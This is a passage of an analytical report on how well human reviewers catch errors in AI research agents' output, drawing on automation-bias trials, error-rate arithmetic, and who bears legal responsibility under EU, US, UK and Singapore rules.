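The most direct recent test is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

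Physicians given the unchanged advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given the faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unchanged advice and 76.1% with the faulty advice.

The average probably understates the harm in the faulty cases, because half of the cases in that group had sound advice. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all. But the comparison group had good advice rather than none, so part of the gap reflects help that the other physicians did not get. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a separate simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below baseline, which suggests that the missing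 help does not explain the whole gap.

Experienced reviewers are less likely to be misled by an AI's errors, but they are still misled often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

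These designs can measure deference well because the researchers know where the errors are. But a mammogram rating or a short case has one conclusion to accept or reject, whereas a research report contains many claims and links to their sources. The hospital's physician could open the cited trial and see that it excluded patients with weak kidneys. The physician would also have far more to read. Errors would probably appear in far fewer than half of all cases, and reviewers who rarely find any may stop looking.

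*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result from a trial in real clinics. Researchers looked for signs that specialists had copied a chatbot's assessments into their own notes. They could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison did not test whether doctors noticed particular mistakes, so it does not show how often they catch errors.

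### Law students using research tools

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that is closer to legal research. It involved 127 law students, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). They completed six legal tasks with Vincent AI (a tool that retrieves legal sources), with OpenAI's o1-preview (a reasoning model that did not retrieve them), or with no AI.

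The tools or the students made the errors in this study in the course of the work. The Centre for the Governance of AI's summary of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that students with Vincent submitted about as many invented facts or sources as students without AI. Students with o1-preview submitted more. The total was 11, according to *Ready for Primetime* by vLex, the company that sells Vincent. Both tools improved the overall quality of the work, but Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports that Vincent barely improved accuracy scores and lowered them on one task.

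The 11 errors show that students missed some of o1-preview's inventions, but not what share, because nobody counted the ones they removed. Students would have caught only one if o1-preview had produced 12, but 189 if it had produced 200. The better result with Vincent may be due more to the tool than to the students' checking.

In a second randomised study, four Minnesota law professors tested about 100 students. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that AI improved students' summaries of legal sources by 50% to 70%, and that those students later did better even without it. In the last task, all participants used AI to revise a memo they had written themselves. Weaker memos often improved, while stronger ones sometimes got worse.

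Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a consultant's account, adds that the students had 20 minutes for this revision. The professors advise lawyers not to use AI when tired or under artificially tight deadlines. The study can't separate automation bias from haste, because all the students had the same time limit. But they were revising their own analysis, which they knew better than a lawyer would know an agent's memo, and some still accepted changes that made it worse.

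### Bank and personnel staff choosing between applicants

Reviewers can also fail by rejecting good advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment with 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a loan or a job. Some decided alone, while others saw recommendations from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans.

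The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants were still just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. They had tended to favour women without AI, but favoured men when they had the generic AI.

Yet participants did not follow either system closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to accept a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Both labels seem partly right, since the discriminatory advice still changed the outcome. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not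 enough to prevent discrimination.

This experiment is the closest to the loan variant in its participants and subject, but it used grades and a small table of characteristics rather than a report with sources. The bias also appeared only across many choices. An officer who reviews one loan report at a time can't see that an agent describes women's finances more harshly than men's, so someone has to compare many reports to detect it.

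### Whether reviewers open the sources at all

None of these experiments tested people on a long text full of references, but academic peer reviewers read such texts. In a survey included in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 reviewers did not thoroughly check references, and 24 had never suspected a fake one in a submission. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported. Peer reviewers are also unpaid and judge mainly the argument, so a lawyer who faces sanctions has much more reason to check references.

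Working links may make an agent's errors harder for reviewers to catch. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated 14 language models as research agents and found that their links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but that they did worst at citing pages that supported their claims. A reviewer who only checks that a link opens a page about the right company will nearly always accept such a citation, even if the page doesn't support the claim.

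An omission leaves no link for a reviewer to check, and Williams argues that reviewing the output can't reveal omissions even in principle. That is slightly too strong for a missing case, because a specialist who knows the case would notice its absence. But people often use a research agent because they don't know the field that well.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies and argues that ineffective human oversight can be worse than none. Most evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies ask. They accept bad recommendations, override good ones, and often trust a system more when it gives explanations, even if it is wrong. Yet the promise of human oversight makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. Without that promise, the agency might have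 tested the system more thoroughly or refused to buy it.

Green cites a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the technology companies blamed the system's users. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In the loan variant, a bank might buy an agent that often confuses people with the same name, reassure its board that an officer reviews every report, and blame the officer for the mistakes that get through.

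Green would require an agency to give a written justification for a system before adopting it, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and to obtain public approval. Walter (2023) similarly argues that people should monitor AI only in uses where human monitoring has been shown to prevent harm. Public approval makes little sense for a private law firm's research tool, but the firm could still ask for evidence that the oversight works.

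The first stage of the argument applies only partly to research agents. Many of Green's examples are risk scores, such as a prediction that a defendant will commit another crime. A judge can't look up whether the prediction is true, and Green reasons that evaluating a prediction is harder than making a new one. But checking whether a judgment names the loan applicant is much easier than finding the judgment, so a human reviewer has a better chance of catching errors in individual citations than Green's evidence suggests. The argument still holds for omissions, and for overall conclusions such as "low risk", which the reviewer could test properly only by repeating much of the research.

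### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The usual reply to Green is that firms can make oversight better. The evidence for the main proposals is uneven.

Training is the most popular remedy, but there is only weak support for relying on it alone. The physicians in the 2025 trial had 20 hours of training and still did worse when given faulty advice. The trial had no untrained group, however, so the training may have prevented a larger drop. Training about specific weaknesses looks more useful. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of how people respond to AI errors. General warnings that AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects, whereas descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people find errors in three fields. A bank would do better to tell its officers that the agent confuses people who share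 a name than to put a disclaimer on every report.

Encountering errors may also make people more careful. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had encountered several fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had encountered none. But students who check more will also find more fabrications, which could explain the difference.

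Forced checks have somewhat better support. Green, who doubts that any design can fully solve the problem, accepts that people make better use of an algorithm if they have to record a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. A loan officer could read the applicant's file and note a first view before opening the agent's report. Blanchard and colleagues found that citations and visible inconsistencies reduce reliance on wrong answers, apparently because they make checking easier, while explanations alone can increase that reliance. Software should therefore show the supporting passage beside each claim and require the reviewer to confirm the important claims. These studies did not test that design, and reviewers could learn to click through it.

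It may be unrealistic to check everything with equal care. In interviews for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), researchers suggested personally checking the citations that a paper's main argument depends on and leaving the less important ones to AI. This approach makes sense for a broker-dealer's memo but not for a court filing.

The best recent trial supports giving reviewers an independent second opinion, though in that trial the opinion came from software. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three models from other companies or model families. That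 group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which of the two signals helped, and the true effect could be small. Unlike a general warning, though, the traffic light showed physicians which cases to check more closely.

A second model used as a checker can miss most errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, on papers into which researchers had inserted 145 errors. With ordinary instructions, both found only a small fraction. Adding one sentence that told them to verify the content roughly doubled the number they found. Today's strongest models would probably do better, but the effect of the instruction is a reason to test a checking agent before trusting it.

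Adding a person to an AI system doesn't guarantee better results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors consulted AI either before or after forming their own opinion. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources, but doctors working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

Giving each reviewer fewer cases is the most obvious remedy, but it has the least direct evidence, since none of these trials varied the caseload. The extra time may help little if reviewers spend it rereading the report instead of reading its sources.

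### How many errors remain

Suppose a bank's agent writes 1,000 loan reports, 5% of them contain one serious error each, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. The number left is:

1,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.60) = 20

The agent made 50 errors, the reviewers corrected 30, and 20 reached a decision. The result depends heavily on the catch rate.

| Catch rate | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
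| 20% | 10 | 40 |
| 40% | 20 | 30 |
| 60% | 30 | 20 |
| 80% | 40 | 10 |
| 90% | 45 | 5 |

Halving the agent's error rate to 2.5% would leave 10 errors uncaught at a 60% catch rate, the same number as raising the catch rate to 80%. Reviewers' behaviour is hard to change, so improving the agent may be easier, which supports Green's point about fixing the system first.

If a report contains 50 errors and a reviewer catches 60% of them, 20 remain. A second reviewer who also catches 60%, independently of the first, would reduce that to eight. But if both read the same summary and trust the same links, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the number could stay close to 20. If 10 of the 50 errors are omissions that nobody could notice from the report, even perfect reviewers would miss those 10.

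Reviewers can also introduce errors. If they wrongly change 3% of the 950 sound reports, they add about 29 mistakes to the 20 they missed. The bank then has about 49 faulty reports, almost as many as if nobody had reviewed them.

An approval log can't show what share of an agent's errors reviewers catch, because it records a missed error as an approval, the same as correct work. Suppose a bank's log records 970 approvals and 30 rejections, and every rejection was justified. The agent may have made 30 errors, all of which reviewers caught, or 50, of which they caught 60%, or 150, of which they caught 20%. The log would be identical in all three cases, but the number of missed errors would be 0, 20 or 120.

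To estimate the catch rate, the bank needs information from outside the log. It could have specialists thoroughly recheck a random 300 of the 970 approved reports. If they find six serious errors, about 19 probably remain among all 970, which implies a catch rate of about 61%. Because that estimate rests on only six errors, the true rate could be from roughly 40% to 80%. The specialists would also have to search for sources independently, or they would miss the same omissions as the original reviewers.

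The bank could instead plant known errors in test reports that can't affect a real applicant. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, the catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 45% and 73%. The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, such as a court judgment against someone else with the applicant's name, or a source that supports only half a sentence. They should also be about as rare as real errors, so that reviewers don't become unusually alert. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine argues for testing human oversight because it works in some settings and fails in others. Its authors found that people didn't learn to disregard bad recommendations, even over several rounds and with an explanation of the algorithm, so a bank should repeat the test instead of assuming its reviewers improve with practice.

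## Who answers for the result

Some errors that reviewers miss will hurt someone. Suppose an agent at a hospital in the EU fails to open a patient's latest kidney test results, reports that the patient's kidneys are normal and recommends a drug. The physician prescribes it, and the patient's kidneys fail. Several companies and people may have to answer for that report, each to a different authority.

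### Three kinds of responsibility

Public authorities enforce regulatory responsibility and can order a company to change its product or pay a fine, even if nobody was harmed. Professional discipline concerns whether a person is fit to practise, and can lead to a physician or lawyer losing their licence. Liability to an injured person means paying compensation, so the claimant has to prove harm and connect it to someone's product or conduct.

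The table traces the kidney report through all three. It assumes that the AI Act's high-risk duties for medical products already apply.

| Who | Regulator | Professional body | Injured patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Duties for general-purpose AI models | No role | Possible claim, if the model was a defective component |
| Agent vendor | Provider under the AI Act and manufacturer under device law | No role | Claim if the software was defective |
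| Hospital | Deployer under the AI Act | No role, though health authorities may act against the hospital | Claim for negligence, often including its employees' mistakes |
| Physician | Usually no duties under the AI Act if the hospital employs the physician | Discipline if the prescribing fell below professional standards | Possible claim for negligence, though the hospital or an insurer often pays |

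In the finance case, the SEC and FINRA would seek to hold the broker-dealer responsible, and could also discipline the analyst. A client who lost money on the memo would have to rely on contract, negligence or securities law. In the law-firm case, a court can sanction the lawyer who signed the filing, and the client can sue for malpractice. The agent's vendor may not be involved in either dispute unless its customer tries to recover the loss from it.

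### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must build in logging and oversight features, prepare the technical documentation, complete the conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and correct faults after sale.

Deployers have the duties that depend on how an organisation uses the system, including those on overseers, logs and instructions. Article 26(4), in the European Commission's online text, also requires a deployer to ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. A hospital that connected the agent to an outdated copy of its laboratory records could breach that duty, even if the agent read the copy accurately.

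A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Deployers must also tell people when an Annex III system helps to make decisions about them. Under Article 86, a refused loan applicant can ask the bank to explain the system's role in the decision, and the bank cannot simply refer the applicant to its vendor.

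The hospital, rather than a physician it employs, is normally the deployer because it uses the agent under its own authority. A physician who buys the same agent for an independent practice would be the deployer. The model developer has a separate duty to tell companies that build on its model what it can and cannot do.

Authorities can fine providers and deployers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching these duties. The Act gives injured people no right to compensation, though a breach may help them prove negligence under national law.

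### How a deployer becomes a provider

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, lists three ways in which a deployer can take on the provider's duties:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, unless a contract allocates the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk.
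- It changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A bank that buys a credit agent, calls it "Credit Scout" and adds its own logo may accidentally become the provider under the rule on names, even if it doesn't change the software. It should agree in writing beforehand that the vendor keeps the provider's duties.

A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system by changing what a system is used for, without changing the technology. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a company that connects a general-purpose system to a recruiting tool. The tool sends CVs and a prompt to the system and returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it uses the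 software for recruiting.

Responsibility is less clear when a company licenses a general assistant for all its staff. In Schnurr's example, personnel officers rank candidates themselves but use the assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills. Treating that as a change of purpose would turn many ordinary customers into providers. The same question arises when bank staff ask a general research agent to compare loan applicants. A bank that knows about the practice and encourages it has a weaker defence than one whose officer broke a clear ban.

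An agent can also end up performing a regulated use without anyone deliberately changing its purpose, for example when an officer asks for background on an applicant and the agent adds a judgement on whether the applicant will repay. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. A bank can reduce this risk by instructing the agent not to draw such conclusions and checking whether it follows that instruction.

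Once a customer becomes the provider of a system, the original provider loses that role for it but generally has to help the customer. The July 2026 amendment specifies that this help includes, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

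That exception applies only to Article 25(2), not to the written agreement with suppliers that Article 25(4) requires. A bank that has become a provider could argue that its vendor is such a supplier and still has to cooperate. The vendor would reply that this makes its exclusion meaningless. The vendor probably has the better argument where it gave a clear warning, but the text does not settle the point. A bank would therefore take a risk by building a credit tool on the assumption that its own argument will win.

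### What a research analyst certifies

Some rules assign responsibility by making a named person sign a statement. The SEC adopted Regulation Analyst Certification in 2003, after investigators found that analysts had publicly recommended shares they disparaged in private. When a broker-dealer publishes a research report, the responsible analyst must certify that the views in it accurately reflect their own views about the securities and their issuers, and must state whether any part of their pay relates to those views.

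The memo on the listed company is a research report if it analyses the company or its securities and gives clients enough information for an investment decision. The regulation defines a research analyst as the natural person primarily responsible for preparing the report's content, so the firm can't name the AI agent as the analyst.

An analyst can truthfully certify an agent's memo if the analyst has studied it and holds the views it expresses. The certificate attests that the analyst sincerely holds those views, and senior analysts have long signed reports that junior colleagues drafted. If the memo concludes that a company will meet its 2027 repayments, an analyst who has read the accounts, checked the repayment dates and agrees can sign. An analyst who skims the memo for five minutes may believe only that the agent is usually right, which is a view about the agent rather than the company.

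Read literally, the regulation does not expressly require any research, and an analyst who skims a memo may sincerely believe it, as people often do when they trust someone else. The certificate covers only the analyst's belief, whereas a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies a reasonable inquiry. An honest analyst who trusted an unchecked memo might therefore satisfy the certification rule even though the firm had breached FINRA's rules on reliable information. A wrong debt figure does not by itself make the certificate false.

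The definition of a research analyst is harder to apply. The person "primarily responsible" for a report is more plausibly the one who decides what it will conclude than the one who does most of the work. An analyst with the evidence, time and authority to reject an agent's conclusions fits that description, but one who only corrects the agent's grammar does not. If the phrase instead means doing most of the work, a memo that an agent researched and wrote may have no research analyst, and the firm could not publish it. No regulator appears to have ruled on which reading is correct.

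Logs can help show that an analyst's certification was false. If the analyst told a colleague that the company would probably default, then asked the agent to make the memo more positive, the two messages together would be strong evidence that the certified views were not the analyst's own.

### The gap in US bank guidance

From 2011, US bank supervisors used SR 11-7 as their main guidance on models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, which supervises national banks) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance covers how banks develop, test and monitor models, and recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by independent experts with enough standing to bring about changes.

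A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, a bank's existing risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for tools the guidance does not cover. If a bank's research agent writes a report based on an applicant's conventional credit score, SR 26-2 covers the model that produced the score but not the agent.

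SR 26-2 does not bind banks even for the models it covers, so its omission of agents matters less than it might seem. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices caused by poor model management. A bank whose agent keeps attributing other people's debts to applicants could therefore face supervisory action even if no guidance covers agents.

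The agencies promised to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). They do not appear to have done so. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, lists no bulletin with such a title.

The list does include a framework for examiners, issued by the OCC (2026) on 4 November and aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI. Like FDA, the OCC now calls AI "super intelligence". The framework ranks uses by their possible consequences rather than by how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. Under this approach, an agent that writes background notes needs lighter controls than one whose reports determine loan decisions.

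Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that a bank's board and managers may identify an accountable executive and an owner for each use. The framework creates no new requirements for banks, but it shows what examiners may ask. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a Reuters report that by June regulators had begun asking about AI during routine examinations.

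State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own list of questions, documents and risk tiers, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State attorneys general want Congress to go further. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their position with that of the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance.

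The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) accepts that rules for statistical models fit language models badly, but criticises the agencies for removing the old framework without replacing it. It asks whether a bank could name the individual accountable for every agent in its critical processes. That is a useful test, though a name alone won't show what went wrong. Guda and colleagues point out that when a lead agent relies on a subagent's findings in a credit case, the audit trail may not make clear where the decision was made. The bank therefore needs a named owner and records that link the agents' work.

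### Named managers in the UK and Singapore

The UK makes individual managers answerable by statute. Under its Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager at a bank, insurer or other authorised firm has a written statement of responsibilities. Section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the regulator act against a manager if it proves three things:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
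2. The manager was responsible for the activity in which the breach occurred.
3. The manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

If an agent's errors lead a UK bank to treat loan applicants unfairly, in breach of the regulator's rules, the manager responsible for lending would need evidence of reasonable steps, such as having the agent tested, giving reviewers realistic caseloads and responding promptly to complaints. The manager would not have to understand the model's code, but would have a poor defence if they relied on the vendor's assurance that the agent worked and never asked for the test results.

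The regime has no separate role for AI. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to explain by the end of the year what it expects of senior managers when AI causes harm. UK firms should check whether the FCA has published that guidance.

Singapore relies more on guidelines. Since 2021, the Monetary Authority of Singapore has expected financial firms to identify the senior managers responsible for their core functions. In November 2025, it proposed guidelines on AI risk that expressly cover generative AI and agents. Under the proposal, boards and senior managers would oversee AI risk, and firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses and assess each use by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. A firm should confirm the final wording and start date before relying on these details.

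Breaking guidelines of this kind is not an offence in Singapore, but the authority can consider it when assessing a firm. The UK regime has more force against individuals, while Singapore's proposal covers agents in more detail. US banks are not subject to a comparable general statute on managers or to binding guidance on agents.

### Compensation under the EU's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective products, even without proof of negligence. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and expressly includes software, whether it runs on the customer's computers or in the cloud. Older products stay under a 1985 directive. The new rules may still apply to an agent launched in 2025 if a later update substantially modifies it.

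The patient would sue under the national law that implements the directive. The agent's vendor is the manufacturer, and the model developer may be liable too if its model was a defective component. A hospital that only uses the agent is not a manufacturer, but it could become one by substantially modifying the agent outside the vendor's control.

The vendor might argue that the patient's complaint is about information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021, the Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The error there was only in the text, whereas the software in the hospital case failed to read a test and then reported a normal result, so the patient can point to a defect in the software itself. The patient's argument seems stronger, but courts have not yet tested it on research agents.

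The patient has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the vendor fails to disclose that evidence
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm
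- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use.

The court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient shows that they are likely but still finds them excessively difficult to prove despite disclosure, especially because the product is technically complex. The vendor can rebut these presumptions.

If the vendor has the log and refuses to produce it, the court presumes a defect. That presumption may not apply if the vendor deleted the log after 30 days under its normal policy, because the log is no longer at its disposal. But the patient could then argue that proof is excessively difficult, and the vendor would have lost its best chance to show that the agent had opened the kidney test and warned the physician.

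An agent that could never produce the required log is a different case, because a recital to the directive treats a product without legally required logging as breaching a safety requirement. The AI Act's logging requirement doesn't apply to the hospital's agent until August 2028, so the patient could not easily use this argument before then.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for professional purposes, and damage to data, unless the data is used for professional purposes. Only natural persons can claim. The directive does not cover pure financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from an injury or from damage to property or data.

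This exclusion removes most claims in the finance and law-firm cases. An investor who loses €50,000 on shares after reading a wrong memo has a purely financial loss, as does a loan applicant who has to borrow at a higher rate. The food company cannot claim under the directive at all, because it is not a natural person.

These claimants need another legal basis. The loan applicant could seek compensation under the GDPR if the bank unlawfully processed inaccurate personal data. The investor and the food company would usually have to show a breach of contract, negligence or a breach of financial law. The European Commission proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove in claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

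### What vendor contracts must secure

Companies can agree in a contract which of them finally pays, but the contract generally can't transfer a firm's duties to its regulator or a lawyer's duties to a court. A vendor also can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured person under the Product Liability Directive. The customer most needs the contract to provide evidence and help that it could not otherwise get.

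| Term | What to ask for | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Log access | An export of every run in a usable format, including the parts that subcontractors hold | A firm can't keep or produce records it never receives |
| Retention | No deletion until the customer confirms the export, and a way to suspend deletion in a dispute | Vendors may delete after weeks, while financial records can last for years |
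| Model changes | Advance notice, the exact version, time to test it and, if possible, a temporary return to the old version | A new model can make earlier tests unreliable |
| Incidents | Notice within a fixed time, preserved logs and staff who can explain them to regulators | The customer may have to report at once and may need the vendor's evidence |

The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, issued with other US agencies in 2023, supports most of these terms. It suggests that banks cover access to data, retention, sharing data with regulators, audit rights and notice of significant operational changes. It does not mention changes of AI model, so a bank should name them expressly. Otherwise, a vendor could treat a new model as routine maintenance.

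Regulators will probably replace that guidance. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), a September proposal would drop the detailed list of contract terms but keep banks liable for what vendors do when carrying out regulated banking activities. Comments are open until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), and the agencies will withdraw the 2023 guidance only when they finish the new version. Banks would still benefit from using the old list as a checklist after that.

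Small firms may have to accept a vendor's standard terms. The Federal Reserve suggests that a bank in this position consider another vendor, do the work itself or negotiate jointly with other banks. A firm that accepts poor terms can still export the record of each run itself and avoid using the agent for work that requires evidence it can't get.

Compensation from a vendor is harder to secure. According to an American Banker article, vendors usually cap their liability at 12 months of fees, though the article gives no data on how common this is. Under such a cap, a firm that pays $200,000 a year and loses $2 million because of a faulty agent would bear $1.8 million of the loss. Its insurance might not cover that amount, because since January 2026 US insurers have been able to add standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies.

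### Whether professionals should bear the blame

McKenzie argues in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors* (2026) that banks are becoming accountable for decision-making systems they did not design and can't see into. Individual professionals are in a worse position, because a bank can refuse a contract, but an employed physician or junior analyst may have to use whichever agent their employer bought. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, and the company that could fix the system has less reason to do so.

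There are still good reasons to hold professionals responsible. A lawyer can check in minutes whether a cited case supports a claim, without knowing anything about the model. The client chose the lawyer and usually has no contract with the agent's vendor. If lawyers could blame the software, they would have less reason to read the cases, and clients would have to trace errors through several companies before anyone corrected them. Professionals have long relied on things they can't fully inspect, such as laboratory tests, and their liability has generally depended on whether that reliance was reasonable.

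A physician can reasonably trust a blood test because the laboratory has known error rates and outside checks. Few research agents have comparable evidence for the tasks professionals give them. Until they do, it is fair to expect physicians to check an agent's work more closely than a blood test, but only if the hospital gives them the time and sources to do so.

The fairest way to divide responsibility depends on who could have prevented the error. If the agent's report linked to the kidney test, the result was plainly abnormal and the physician had time to open it, the physician should bear much of the responsibility. If the hospital allowed two minutes per patient, or did not give physicians access to the linked records, the hospital should bear more of it. If the agent failed to load the test but displayed a normal result with a link to an older one, the vendor should answer for the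 error, which even a careful physician might have missed.

Existing EU law can achieve all three results when the injury is physical. It works less well for purely financial losses, because the injured person has to prove someone's fault and the vendor's contract may limit what the firm can recover. Professional discipline doesn't solve this problem, since it applies only to licensed people. A firm that buys an agent with capped vendor liability and no access to its logs has chosen that risk and should not pass it on to the employee who signs the report.
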